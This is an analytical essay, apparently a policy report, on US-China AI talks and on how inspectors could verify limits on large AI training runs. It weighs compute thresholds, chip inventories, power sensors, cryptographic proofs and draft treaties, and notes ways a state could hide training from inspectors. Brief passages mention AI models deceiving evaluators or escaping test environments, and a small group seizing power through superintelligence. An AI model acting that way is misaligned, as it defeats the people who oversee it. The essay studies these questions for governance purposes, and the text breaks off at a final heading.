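Trump told the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" superintelligence, though he said it has "some bad elements" that need watching. After the military understanding, Bessent said that "we must stay ahead" and that American laboratories at the frontier were the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models.

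When Trump wrote in September that he wanted to leave AI where it was, he added, "That is China's position also", but China's own statements do not put it so bluntly. Asked on 14 September about American calls to slow the most advanced development, the foreign ministry replied that threat narratives and "vicious competition" would only disrupt global governance. Zhao reads this as an objection to Amodei's framing, not as a verdict on any particular way of slowing down. But China's latest five-year plan calls on the country to "seize the commanding heights" of science and technology, and Beijing regards many American controls as attempts to preserve America's lead.

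Chinese concern about AI has grown since Geneva. The latest safety framework from an official standards committee lists the risks of models improving themselves, deceiving their evaluators and breaking out of test environments. These are much the same risks that Chinese delegates dismissed in 2024. The framework is only guidance, and Concordia AI, a research group that follows Chinese AI safety, found that five of ten leading Chinese developers had published safety test results with any release in the past year. Both governments are concerned about AI and agree that it needs watching, but they have not yet agreed to build less of it.

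### Three views of the next step

Just before the Beijing summit, the R Street Institute advised the negotiators to talk but sign nothing. It cites the biological weapons convention and the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which capped battleship tonnage. Japan announced in 1934 that it was leaving the treaty, and R Street argues that the other navies had spent years by then planning around limits their rival no longer recognised. It says AI does not even have an equivalent of tonnage to count. R Street would accept crisis channels and voluntary norms, but does not want the negotiators to agree to binding commitments or "verifiable metrics" under any circumstances.

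The naval example is weaker than it looks because Japan left the treaty openly, with two years' notice, and until then the treaty had restrained Japanese battleships too.

R Street also objects to the Treasury's role in the talks because it thinks the Treasury should not set technical norms. *US-China Strategic AI Dialogue (SAID) Proposal*, which Bill Bishop drafted with an AI model, would keep Bessent and He in charge for their political weight and add the White House science office to run the technical work. The Korea Times gives a different reason to separate AI from trade. If the same officials handle both, they can use a safety measure to bargain over tariffs or soybeans.

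Two participants in a long-running unofficial dialogue between Brookings and Tsinghua University in Beijing want firmer promises about a few uses of AI. Melanie Sisson of Brookings proposes that only humans be able to start an AI-enabled cyberattack on the other country's nuclear command systems or vital infrastructure. Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University in Shanghai would ban AI from deciding on its own to use nuclear weapons or attack nuclear command systems. Jiang also wants protection for energy, finance and healthcare, a military hotline for AI incidents, and a shared definition of "meaningful human control", so that the two governments cannot use the term for different degrees of autonomy. Neither government has publicly endorsed the proposals.

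These rules require little from either side's AI industry, which is their main attraction. Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) suggests that agreement may be easier on issues involving both AI and nuclear weapons than on other issues in either field. But the victim of a cyberattack could rarely prove that no human had ordered it. The promises would therefore have to depend on self-interest, since a state that lets software attack its rival's nuclear command risks a war it did not choose.

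The Institute for Progress wants the United States to use the dialogue to write joint guidelines with China on the risks of rapid gains in AI capability, and to prepare verification measures. It also proposes a US consortium of government and industry to build testing facilities and a fully verifiable data centre. It wants both governments to already have the means to check compliance with a limit if AI that automates its own research turns out to be dangerous, but it does not call for a slowdown now.

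This contradicts R Street's advice, but it seems the better choice. Research into verification doesn't commit anyone to a treaty, and without it nobody will ever properly test the claim that AI limits are impossible to verify. However, the Institute for Progress also recommends tighter controls on chips and chipmaking equipment, to give the United States more time and leverage. Beijing may see the research and the controls as a single plan to contain China, and decline to help with the verification. The United States could still build the data centre and try the methods on its own companies first.

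## Checking a limit on AI training: what inspectors could measure and what they would learn

An agreement to declare large AI training runs would need most of the same checks as a ban on them, because in both cases inspectors would have to find undeclared runs. Daley, the chief AI officer of Western University in Canada, uses such an agreement between the United States and China as a test case. It would apply to any run above a set amount of compute on covered chips, and an undeclared or unmonitored run would be a violation.

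National law would require laboratories, cloud providers and owners of large clusters to keep tamper-evident records, which show whether anyone has altered them. A jointly controlled secretariat would receive a narrow selection of these records and compare them with lists of chips and other evidence. If they did not match, its staff would request a visit under managed access. The two governments would agree beforehand on what counts as a serious breach and what happens after one. Daley leaves out other countries for simplicity, but a real agreement would need help from any country that hosts large numbers of chips.

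### How big a declared run would be

Suppose the threshold is 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP. In real training an H100 manages about 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> operations a second, some 40% of its theoretical maximum, so

training time in seconds = 10<sup>26</sup> / (number of chips × 4 × 10<sup>14</sup>).

A worked example in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* allows 1,500 watts for each H100 and its share of the surrounding computer equipment, not including cooling.

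| Chips | Time for 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP | Power before cooling |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 29 days | 150 MW |
| 10,000 | 290 days | 15 MW |
| 1,000 | 8 years | 1.5 MW |

A site with 100,000 chips would draw more power than 100,000 American homes. It would need a large grid connection and rows of cooling equipment, which satellites can photograph. A 15-megawatt building could pass for a factory or an ordinary data centre, but a training run there would take nearly ten months. Chinese models have trailed American ones by seven months on average, so the secret model might be out of date before it was finished.

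That protection will weaken. Chips four times as fast would cut the 290 days to about 72. Engineers have also steadily reduced how much data distant sites must exchange to train one model together, so a state could spread a training run over several modest buildings.

The largest sites could finish the same run before inspectors got inside. Epoch AI's estimates imply that SpaceX's Colossus 2 has the capacity of about 1.2 million H100s, enough to complete the run in two and a half days. Chemical weapons inspectors can take four and a half days after landing to get inside a suspect site. Either these sites need continuous monitoring, or the threshold has to be much higher than 10<sup>26</sup>.

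### Counting chips and visiting sites

Daley's agreement depends mostly on ruling out undeclared uses of compute. Baker and colleagues split this into two questions: whether the declarations account for everything that known data centres did, and whether anyone has hidden data centres or a large collection of chips scattered over many places.

A chip inventory helps inspectors detect hidden data centres. The parties could record each chip when it leaves the factory and ask about any that go missing. The inventory would have to be quite accurate, because a state with a million chips could fill a 10,000-chip cluster by misreporting 1% of them.

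Chips already in use are harder to count, especially those smuggled into China. If Beijing declared the smuggled chips, it would give Washington evidence against the smugglers and might lose that source of supply. If it left them out, the inventory would miss perhaps a third of China's compute. A treaty would probably need an amnesty for chips declared at the start, which American export-control officials would probably oppose.

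Inspectors could then visit the declared sites to count machines, compare serial numbers with the inventory and check whether cables led anywhere unexpected. But the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, a research group at Oxford University, points out that without special tools, a person in the same room as a computer can learn essentially nothing about what it is computing.

Inspectors who visit without instruments would learn very little about whether the host is keeping to the limit on training, but they might learn a good deal that the host wants to hide. Daley's examples are how fast a country can mobilise its compute, where its bottlenecks are, which sites do national security work and how a leading laboratory organises its most valuable process.

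### Six layers of evidence

Baker and colleagues draw on published research and 18 expert interviews to describe six layers of checks on activity that uses thousands of AI chips for several months. In principle, a full version of any layer could verify compliance by itself, with the others as backup.

| Layer | What it would examine | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | The chip's own record of its activity | A rival may distrust the supplier, and insecure chips may need replacing |
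| Network taps | Data passing between chips | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
| Analog sensors | Physical signals such as power use | Analysts also need a trusted cluster to rerun work |
| Whistleblower programmes | What staff report | The people in on the secret may be few and loyal |
| Interviews | Inconsistencies in what staff say | Some people lie well |
| National intelligence | Human sources, intercepted messages, hacked systems | Other governments cannot easily check the findings |

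*US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), a Safe AI Forum paper by Chinese and Western researchers, discusses three complementary approaches, based on oversight, proof and infrastructure. Visits, interviews and whistleblowers fit most naturally under oversight, and cryptographic evidence under proof. Taps, sensors and secured chips belong to infrastructure. The paper starts from the need to turn broad goals into concrete claims that someone can check. "AI must stay under human control" is too broad to check, but someone could check the claim that "this site ran no training job above 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP in March". Shih and colleagues also say the mechanisms vary in maturity and need more testing, with public authorities and industry taking part.

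### Listening to the power supply

An instrument outside the chip lets inspectors take measurements without having to trust the chip. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tested a coil that measures the current flowing into an AI chip. The recordings covered 23.4 hours while the chip was idle, training a model, or running one to answer queries (inference).

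Kimpson fitted a detector only to permitted work (idling and inference), so it needed no examples of cheating and flagged anything that looked different. It flagged at least 99.9% of short slices of forbidden training, including training disguised in five ways. In continuous use, it caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among permitted work, after a median delay of three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work.

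These results are impressive, but a data centre is much bigger. If each of 100,000 chips produced a false alarm every 8.8 hours, inspectors would get more than 11,000 an hour. That rate is uncertain because it is based on a single alarm. A large training run keeps thousands of chips busy together, so inspectors could ignore isolated alarms and respond only when many occur at once. Someone would have to test this approach on a real cluster, against an operator trying to defeat it.

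The detector also depends on an accurate sample of permitted work. When Kimpson left idle periods out of the sample, the detector's alarm was on for 99.97% of idle time, an error nobody could overlook. But if an operator corrupts the sample, the detector can miss hidden training, so inspectors would have to supervise the recording. And because the detector treats all training as forbidden, it suits sites that promise to do none, whereas Daley's agreement would allow undeclared training below the threshold.

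To check a limit on training, inspectors would need to know how much training a site had done. *FLOP around and find out LLM training workload size* estimates this from power use, memory activity and traffic between chips, without looking at the operator's code. The test used one machine with two Nvidia V100 chips, a model introduced in 2017, and 88 variations of training job to calibrate the estimator. On jobs not used for calibration, the median error was 10.4%, so half of the estimates were off by more than that.

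An error of that size would matter little if the parties agreed on a grey zone around the threshold, but a great deal if politicians treated every reading of 1.05 × 10<sup>26</sup> as a breach.

### Repeating the work

*A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* proposes using network taps to capture evidence of each piece of work, which could give inspectors a closer look at what the chips computed. Because these records contain business secrets and customers' data, the host would keep them and first commit to their contents, for example with a digital fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the record. The other side would then pick records at random, and secured machines would repeat the calculations and compare the results.

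Random samples keep the cost down. If a share *f* of the records is false and inspectors check *n* of them, the chance of finding at least one false record is

1 − (1 − *f*)<sup>*n*</sup>.

If 1% of a site's records were false, 300 random checks would have a 95% chance of catching at least one, whether the site had produced a million records or a billion. This assumes that checking a false record reliably exposes it. Baker and colleagues give two reasons not to assume this yet. Nobody has a proven way to confirm from network data that a cluster ran only the work its owner claims, and researchers still need tests to detect code and data designed to deceive inspectors who rerun only part of the work.

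Even a perfect rerun shows only that the declared work took place. To show that the site did no other work, the operator must account for all of its computing capacity. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart, 2025), a survey of possible checks, describes the method. Inspectors add up the verified uses and subtract them from what the chips could have done. The site passes if too little capacity is left for a forbidden training run.

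Scher and Thiergart rate the method as moderately feasible and possible within a year, but they note that chips often repeat operations to save memory, so a training run that officially took 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP may really have taken 1.5 × 10<sup>25</sup>. The declaration would then omit a third of the chips' work even though the operator had done nothing wrong.

In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose that AI companies log every use of their chips, sort the uses into categories such as serving customers and improving models, and publish each category's share, perhaps every two weeks. Outside auditors would check the results. Dean and Larsen consider this basic method too weak to verify a slowdown, because a slowdown would give companies strong reasons to game it. They estimate that auditors could limit the remaining error to about 6% with extra measures.

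The number of chips in the 6% margin depends on the size of the site. At a site with 100,000 H100s, it is 6,000 chips, which would need 16 months to reach 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP. At Colossus 2, it is around 70,000 chips, which could reach that total in about six weeks if a cheat could use the whole margin for a single run. The estimate also concerns companies that answer to their own country's laws. Even in that setting, Dean and Larsen worry about dishonest executives and about conspiracies that the leadership doesn't know about. A government that ordered the cheating could also pressure the auditors.

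### Proof without disclosure

Cryptography might let a laboratory prove a statement about its work without revealing the work. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) distinguishes proofs that a particular model produced a particular answer, that every step of a training run followed from the declared data, and that the training had some narrower property. The narrower proofs can require much less computation. One kind shows that a finished model reaches a claimed score on inputs that an auditor picks, and the computation it requires does not grow with the length of the training. Such a proof would be little use for Daley's agreement, since the score does not show how much compute went into the model.

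Proofs that a particular model produced an answer have improved quickly. On 2 November 2026, Anthropic published FlashProve, a prototype built with researchers at EPFL, MIT and the company StarkWare. A model's owner publishes a fingerprint of the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behavior, then attaches a proof to each reply. Anyone with the fingerprint can check the proof without seeing the weights.

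Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* reports a test of FlashProve on Llama 4 Maverick, a Meta model with 400 billion parameters. On one H100 chip, the system proved about 110 tokens a second (a token is a word or part of one). A proof covering 1,024 tokens was about 19 megabytes, and an ordinary processor checked it in 17 to 21 seconds. Producing the proofs took about 72 times as much chip time as producing the replies, and 94 times under the heaviest load. FlashProve takes about nine seconds to prove 1,000 tokens from this model. An earlier system needed 14.3 hours, according to Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026).

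A 72-fold overhead rules out proving every reply but allows spot checks. Proving one reply in a thousand would add about 7% to the chip time. Infobae notes that the prototype handles at most 1,024 tokens of text, far less than a normal conversation, and works only with models that activate only part of their network for each token. Its proofs cover a version of the model that uses whole-number arithmetic and makes no random choices, so the replies customers get may differ. The time taken to produce a proof might also leak information about the weights.

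FlashProve does not prove anything about training, and the evidence that this can be done is much weaker. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) presents a method for proving that a language model went through its declared training, but its performance figures come from timing individual operations on one server with synthetic data and adding up the results. The figures cover models of 125 million to 13 billion parameters, the largest of which is about a thirtieth the size of Llama 4 Maverick.

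*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates proofs of training as still needing research and development. It describes an alternative from the researcher Yonadav Shavit, who thought cryptographic proofs were too inefficient at this scale. He suggested that the two sides agree on a neutral cluster they both trust and repeat parts of the training there.

Chinese scholars are also interested in this work. Dong's Tsinghua University article, *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, argues that cryptography can already show an outsider that something happened without revealing a model's weights or data. That is right for a short reply from FlashProve, but not yet for a frontier training run. Anthropic has released FlashProve's code for anyone to use, so Chinese engineers can examine it without asking for access. If China's regulator distrusts American chips, open code is probably a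 better place to start than American hardware.

### Asking people

Whistleblower programmes need no new technology, and Baker and colleagues consider them ready to use. Staff could report violations privately to a designated body, under rules narrow enough to keep other secrets out of the reports. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Summary* (2026) notes that such programmes have helped expose misconduct in other sensitive industries. But in those cases the government usually wanted to know about the misconduct. An engineer in Shanghai or San Francisco who reported a secret state project to a body with foreign members would risk a treason charge.

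The Soviet biological weapons programme was huge, yet it ran for about 16 years before an important defector came forward. A training run may last a month and need far fewer people. Inspectors could expose inconsistencies sooner by interviewing staff, particularly if they questioned them separately, but a government could coach its staff. Better lie detection might help, though Baker and colleagues warn that governments could abuse it.

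Intelligence agencies can look for violations without the other side's permission, and will do so with or without a treaty. Intelligence gathering is also the only one of the six layers that offers a way to look for an undeclared site without first getting cooperation from someone inside the other country's system. However, a government that finds something may not want to reveal how, and other countries may not believe its claim.

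Several imperfect checks could add up to a good one. If three independent checks each caught half of all violations, together they would catch 88%. In the earlier arithmetic on cheating, that was enough when the prize for undetected cheating was 20, but not when it was 50. Six such checks would catch 98%, which was enough for a prize of 100. But a government that controls the site, the staff and the records may be able to defeat several checks at once, so the real detection rate would be lower.

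### What is ready now

Simple inventories, visits, interviews and whistleblower programmes could start soon. Some recent Nvidia chips already offer confidential computing, which can support claims about a computation while keeping its data private. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative says this works today on a limited scale for computations that are not very sensitive. Highly sensitive ones would need serious investment in secure data centres.

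No one has shown that the technical layers would work together in a large data centre against a hostile government. Baker and colleagues found a plausible answer to every problem they identified, but they expect that operators could get around the chip features, taps and sensors until researchers make substantial progress. Engineers still have to build suitable taps, tamper-proof enclosures and small clusters that both sides can secure. They also have no reliable way to check that a finished chip matches its published design.

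Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Verification for International AI Governance* concludes, on deliberately pessimistic assumptions, that rules on data centres could become verifiable within a few years with serious effort. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* is more confident, and suggests that inspectors start with the jobs that use the most compute and check whether they serve capability research. That could work with a cooperative company, but an operator who mislabelled a job would be unlikely to list it among the largest.

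The estimate of "a few years with serious effort" seems about right for a system that could catch a very large violation, but it would be too optimistic for one that had to catch every violation. Nobody has made a serious effort to build such a system so far.

### Who would do the inspecting

Each power could send its own inspectors, as Washington and Moscow did under the missile treaties. Neither would then have to wonder whether a foreign official was careless or under the other's influence. But fear of spying would be greatest under this arrangement, and every other country would have to trust the two governments' account of the result.

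Daley's joint secretariat would show the same evidence to both sides, so neither could easily invent a violation. Its staff might still take orders from their own governments, and the two governments could deadlock over an ambiguous record. The secretariat would also need partners with real authority inside each country. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities of the Coming U.S.-China AI* finds that many Chinese ministries and agencies have a stake in AI, but none has clear authority to judge the risks of frontier AI.

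An international agency would do more to reassure countries outside the deal, which might otherwise suspect the two powers of hiding each other's violations. The essay *Keep the Future Human* proposes chips that report their use directly to such an agency, which would also negotiate limits for member states to make law. Washington and Beijing would have less reason to like an international agency, because officials from many countries would handle information about the two governments' most valuable facilities, and either government could suspect the agency of favouring the other. If the agency found a violation, it would have no more power over a superpower than the IAEA has.

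Sealed devices that both sides have examined could remove the problem of inspectors remembering what they saw at a site, if the devices report only whether the work matches the declaration. Governments would then worry about whether the device in the data centre was identical to the one they had tested, and whether a supplier had hidden something in it. China's regulator had a similar suspicion about Nvidia's H20 chip in 2025.

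Designers have proposed some answers to that suspicion. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* reports a recommendation to build the checking processor from open-source designs that anyone can audit. The network-tap proposal would repeat each sampled calculation on several different kinds of trusted machine, so that one compromised supplier could not falsify the result. Its companion article, *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, assumes two hostile states with the best hackers in the world. It requires a monitoring system either to be very likely to catch evasion or to keep evasion too small to matter, without making the site less secure.

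The best arrangement is probably to use sealed devices to collect the routine evidence and a joint secretariat to handle disputes, including what to do when a device reports a mismatch. Both governments' intelligence services would look for sites that have no devices.

### How better monitoring could make agreement harder

Daley's claim that the problems of verification aggravate one another rests on a process with four steps. Coe and Vaynman's trade-off supplies the first part, and Gallagher's point that politicians decide what is adequate supplies the rest:

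1. A government fears spying, so it restricts access to its data centres.
2. Restricted access leaves doubt about whether it is complying.
3. Opponents of the deal in the other country use that doubt to demand more certainty.
4. More certainty requires more access, which makes the fear of spying worse.

AI speeds this up because it can extract more from the same data. A series of harmless-looking usage reports might reveal the timing of a laboratory's experiments, and a record of failures might show how reliable a country's computers are. A rival can also store the reports and analyse them years later with better systems, so a government has to consider what those systems might find before it hands anything over.

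The history of nuclear testing suggests that the process can also run the other way, since better seismology helped reduce the number of inspections Washington demanded. But making a seismometer in Norway better at recording explosions did not make it better at revealing how a Soviet factory worked. In AI, the same improvement can make violations easier to detect and reveal more about how developers work, so Daley's worry seems well founded. This is only a tendency, though, and its strength depends on how much the two governments want a deal.

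His main remedy, which he calls filterability, is a monitoring system that separates the evidence of compliance from everything else and lets the inspected country check what the other side collected and kept. Covers over warheads did something similar under New START. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI* also proposes that the parties define a narrow set of claims to verify and withhold other information. Amodo develops monitoring hardware, so it has a commercial interest in the idea.

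Daley cites recent work that measured and reduced leaks in six limited verification tasks, but he says it is still conjecture whether the approach would hold up against a hostile state. His agreement also requires each country to announce its largest training runs, so no filter could hide from a rival when each run was due to start or that it was above the threshold. The agreement exists to provide that warning, but a laboratory might consider the date of its next big model a valuable secret.

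Daley also wants specialists to test possible evasion methods before negotiators take fixed positions. The specialists would use assumptions that both sides had accepted, name their funders and report ranges of uncertainty. A panel with security clearance could handle sensitive tests and publish only its conclusions. Opponents could then no longer cite every imaginable trick as proof that the agreement was worthless. They could still reject the panel, and Daley admits that this remedy fails if the governments do not trust the panel.

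Finally, he proposes quick challenges and graduated penalties, such as extra inspections or suspending access to each other's markets. The penalties would have to begin while a run was still under way. This is possible when runs last a month, but if they last two days, the two governments would have to rely on automatic monitoring and decide on the first response in advance.

Daley says these measures would slow the process rather than stop it, which seems fair. They would help two governments that wanted an agreement and had to persuade their sceptics, but would do little for a government that preferred to race. Cankaya, in *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector*, thinks the lack of good verification encourages people to see an arms race as inevitable, but also reports no clear consensus on how much a working system would change governments' decisions.

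### When less compute is enough

Inspectors could measure compute perfectly and still not know how dangerous a model was. Suppose developers halve the compute they need for a given capability each year. After three years, a model that once took 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP would take 1.25 × 10<sup>25</sup>, and 10,000 of the same H100s could train it in 36 days at a 15-megawatt site without anyone having to declare it.

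The parties could lower the threshold, but the agreement would then cover more sites and companies, and inspectors would need access to more places with no connection to frontier AI. Efficiency gains would thus contribute to the process Daley describes. His remedies do not address this directly, though he says what the parties monitor will have to change over time.

Compute can also improve a model in ways that a count of its training operations leaves out. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute based AI policies* gives three examples: learning from a stronger model's outputs, generating artificial training data, and running a separate model to score the answers. Reasoning models are another example, because they can do more by computing for longer after training ends.

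In *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, Ord (2025) argues that the effect of this shift depends on where the extra inference happens. Serving customers with it makes each use of the model more expensive, while using it inside the laboratory as part of a more complex training programme makes it harder to distinguish running a model from training one. Kimpson's detector treats inference as permitted work, so it would not flag a site that spent months generating data for the next model, and inspectors would have to find out where the data went.

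Sceptics regard this as the fatal weakness. The New Indian Express argues that satellites can count missiles, but nobody can measure an AI's rate of self-improvement. NIPP, an American defence think tank, argues that arms control, which works by counting and capping weapons, does not suit a general-purpose technology. The objection is strong against a permanent limit on what AI can do, but weaker against Daley's agreement, which needs only a rough sign that a large training run is under way. A frontier run still takes many chips and a lot of power, and it leaves evidence before anyone can use the model.

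Testing the models themselves would be more direct, but MIRI considers it difficult to evaluate what frontier systems can do. Testing would also give inspectors access to what the laboratories most want to protect. For now, compute is the better measure, provided that the parties can revise the threshold often. Each change to a threshold in the treaty's main text might need a two-thirds vote in the US Senate, so it would be better to put the threshold in a technical annex that the joint secretariat could update.

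## Draft agreements led by the United States and China

Two groups that fear superintelligence have described in detail what a full agreement between the United States and China might contain. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit, published a draft treaty in November 2025 that would halt progress in frontier AI, possibly for decades. In July 2026, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published Plan A, a scenario in which the two countries keep developing AI, but slowly and in public. Both groups assume that each government expects the other to cheat.

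### MIRI's halt

MIRI's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, sorts training runs by size.

| Training compute | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP | No report or approval needed |
| 10<sup>22</sup> to 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP | American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve in writing |
| Above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP | Banned |
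| Above 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP of further training on a model that predates the treaty | Banned |

The main limit is 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, a hundredth of the limit in the previous section's example. Between 50 and 100 models had passed it by mid-2025, including DeepSeek's R1, at about 4 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP. People could keep using those models, since many are already public and nobody could recall them. MIRI chose a low limit because no one can predict the scale at which a model becomes dangerous.

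Any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a declared and monitored facility. Governments would have 120 days to find and register these clusters. They would then update the register every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving chips. Under MIRI's fairly optimistic assumptions about speed, 16 H100s would take a week to reach the lower threshold and two years to reach the main limit, so a hobbyist would not break the rules by accident.

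Clusters too big to be legal but small enough to hide are harder to deal with. MIRI expects that governments could easily find sites with 100,000 chips and probably those with 10,000. It is unsure about 1,000, and thinks the search may become quite difficult below 100. At the same assumed speed, 1,000 hidden H100s would pass the main limit in 12 days. MIRI set that limit below the level it considers dangerous, so passing it would not in itself be a catastrophe, and the same chips would need more than three years to reach 10<sup>26</sup>. The hidden cluster becomes a serious threat if researchers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less compute.

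The draft therefore also restricts research. It cites an estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, a model that once took 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP would fit under the limit after a little over four years. The draft would ban or control work on more efficient training, training spread over many sites, and better AI chips. It would also forbid anyone to fund, teach or publish banned work. Research on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis, would remain unrestricted.

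American and Chinese officials would interview researchers, track where they work and place auditors in companies that used to do AI research. MIRI estimates that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, few enough for intelligence agencies to follow. But some 70,000 people attend the main AI conferences, and millions know the basics. A few researchers might also pursue an alternative to today's methods on ordinary computers, and MIRI admits that foreign governments could miss such a small project. The research ban is the weakest part of the draft, but without it the training limit would slowly stop working.

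Another weakness of the draft has become more serious since publication. The draft lets people run existing models because, in August 2025, these did not seem able to contribute much to building a superintelligence. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues describe AI as superhuman at many aspects of software development and see empirical support for rapid progress towards fully automated AI research. If permitted models can do the banned research, inspectors will have to monitor what models in large data centres are being used for, which MIRI says would require more invasive measures.

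### Two founders, each with a veto

A Coalition Technical Body would coordinate monitoring, decide which training methods to allow and propose changes to the thresholds. In an emergency, its director-general could change a threshold immediately, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the Executive Council approved it. The council would at first have two members, the United States and China. It could act only when both agreed, and either could veto the technical body's decisions.

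Other countries could recommend amendments, but the two founders could change the treaty for everyone. A Japanese university that wanted to train a medium-sized model would need written permission from both an American and a Chinese inspector. Governments that complain that the Non-Proliferation Treaty is unequal would find this one considerably more so.

Under MIRI's draft, any party could ask for a challenge inspection. If the council agreed, the host would have 24 hours to open the site, and foreign officials could meanwhile watch it and search anyone who left. No country would have to accept more than 20 such inspections a year. The deadline is much shorter than the chemical weapons convention's, but the voting rule is weaker. A single founder could stop an inspection, even one of its own territory, whereas stopping a chemical inspection requires three quarters of the OPCW's council.

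The vetoes also affect what happens to a violator. The draft sets out a ladder of responses:

1. The accuser asks for an explanation, which the accused must acknowledge within 36 hours and provide within five days.
2. If the answer does not satisfy the accuser, the council gathers evidence and may order an inspection.
3. If the council finds a violation, it can demand more monitoring, make the violator give up chips or call for sanctions.
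4. As a last resort, states may sabotage, seize or bomb the facilities.

A founder accused of cheating could block the second and third steps. The fourth needs no vote, and any party with credible evidence may act. The others promise not to treat a measured attack as a provocation. If the United States or China accused the other of cheating, it would therefore have few options between a letter of complaint and an air strike, other than its own sanctions. Neither country seems likely to keep a promise not to retaliate if the other bombed its data centres.

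Continuous monitoring at declared sites would protect the founders from each other better than the ladder would. Each founder would also see everything the technical body learned and keep using its own spies and satellites. But if the United States expelled the inspectors from Colossus 2, the site's chips could pass the main limit in about 36 minutes, at the speed assumed in the previous section. A withdrawing state would have to give 12 months' notice and surrender or disable its chip clusters, which no superpower seems likely to do.

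### Who else the founders need

MIRI's draft agreement makes the United States and China the founders because they lead in AI and neither can stop the race alone. MIRI estimates that a pause by the United States alone would last about six months before a Chinese company caught up, and that a joint pause without global enforcement might last a couple of years before someone elsewhere caught up.

The treaty therefore has to cover every country, including any that do not join. Members would refuse to sell AI chips or chipmaking equipment to outsiders and could act against any outsider that tried to build a superintelligence. Countries that joined could have chips if they accepted monitoring. This form of partial adoption is much more coercive than that of the landmine ban, which leaves outsiders free to make mines.

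The plan could work because the chip industry is concentrated in a few companies. TSMC in Taiwan makes around 90% of the most advanced logic chips. ASML in the Netherlands is the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet machines used to print them, and two or three companies dominate the specialized memory that AI chips need. China's chip industry is smaller but growing. An embargo by other countries could not shut it down, which is another reason to include China in the agreement.

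Most of these companies are outside the two founding countries, so the embargo would need at least the Netherlands, South Korea and Taiwan. Taiwan is especially awkward because China claims it as its own territory. MIRI suggests copying an existing nuclear arrangement. Taiwan is not a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it accepts IAEA inspections under an agreement with the agency and the United States. China would have to accept a similar arrangement for Taiwan's most valuable factories.

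The coalition would also need the countries that already have many chips, because those chips would stay useful for several years after an embargo began. A nuclear-armed state that refused to join, such as Russia or India, could probably deter an attack on its data centres. So perhaps a dozen states would still have to cooperate, though not all of them would need a seat on the council. MIRI expects most countries to sign once they understand the danger, but the technology's main suppliers would know how badly the founders needed them and could bargain hard.

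### Plan A's slower race

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, co-written by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, describes Plan A as if it had succeeded. It recommends the plan but does not predict that governments will adopt it. In the story, the United States and China make a deal in 2029, a year before AI would otherwise have fully automated AI research, and superintelligence does not arrive until 2040.

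In their introduction to an interview with Kokotajlo, Rodriguez and Cox describe the years between as a cautious decade for spreading the technology's power widely and solving alignment, the problem of making AI pursue the goals its makers intend. They say economic growth would still roughly double every year.

The United States would give up its technological lead. In return, it would no longer have to race a secret Chinese project and would worry less that haste at its own companies would lead to disaster. China would get access to research it now lacks and time for its companies to catch up, but would have to open its laboratories and data centres to outside scrutiny. Dozens of companies around the world would reach the frontier. The authors want that many because they fear that even a well-controlled superintelligence could let a tiny group, or one person, take over the world.

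*AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* defends the plan and lists its rules for chips. Factories, large buyers and data centres would register with their governments and accept inspections, and owners would need permission to resell chips. Data centres that train models would publish basic facts, such as the size of their training runs, and let someone verify that they were running the declared code. Eventually the chips would carry cryptographic software letting either the United States or China halt them at any time. The essay compares these rules to American controls on addictive medicines, which are a nuisance for pharmacies but have not turned the country into a police state.

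That is a fair answer to people who worry that an agreement would restrict their laptops. The plan estimates that training one frontier model would require linking 5 to 10% of the world's phones and computers, which China could not do in secret. The largest decentralised run so far reached about 0.1% of frontier scale, and it used specialised AI chips. If the total computing power of consumer devices seemed likely to double, possible responses under the plan would be a cap on their production or redesigned chips that could not train AI.

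Hidden AI chips are a bigger worry. Friedman's *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* reports that the AI 2040 plan seeks declarations and monitoring retrofits for about 99% of the world's AI compute. If the remaining 1% were all in China, it would equal a tenth of Epoch AI's estimate of China's current compute.

Companies would have to publish their AI research, but after 2030 they could no longer release new models for anyone to download. New models would stay in monitored data centres, though outsiders would know how they were made. The ban on downloads would mostly affect Chinese companies, which make most of the open models.

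Public research would make cheating harder in some ways and easier in others. If legitimate laboratories published everything, a secret project would stand out more, and it could not build a lead just by hoarding methods that others were about to publish. But a cheat with 1% of the world's compute could start from the best published methods and add its own secret improvements. It is unclear which effect would be larger.

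### Computers as hostages

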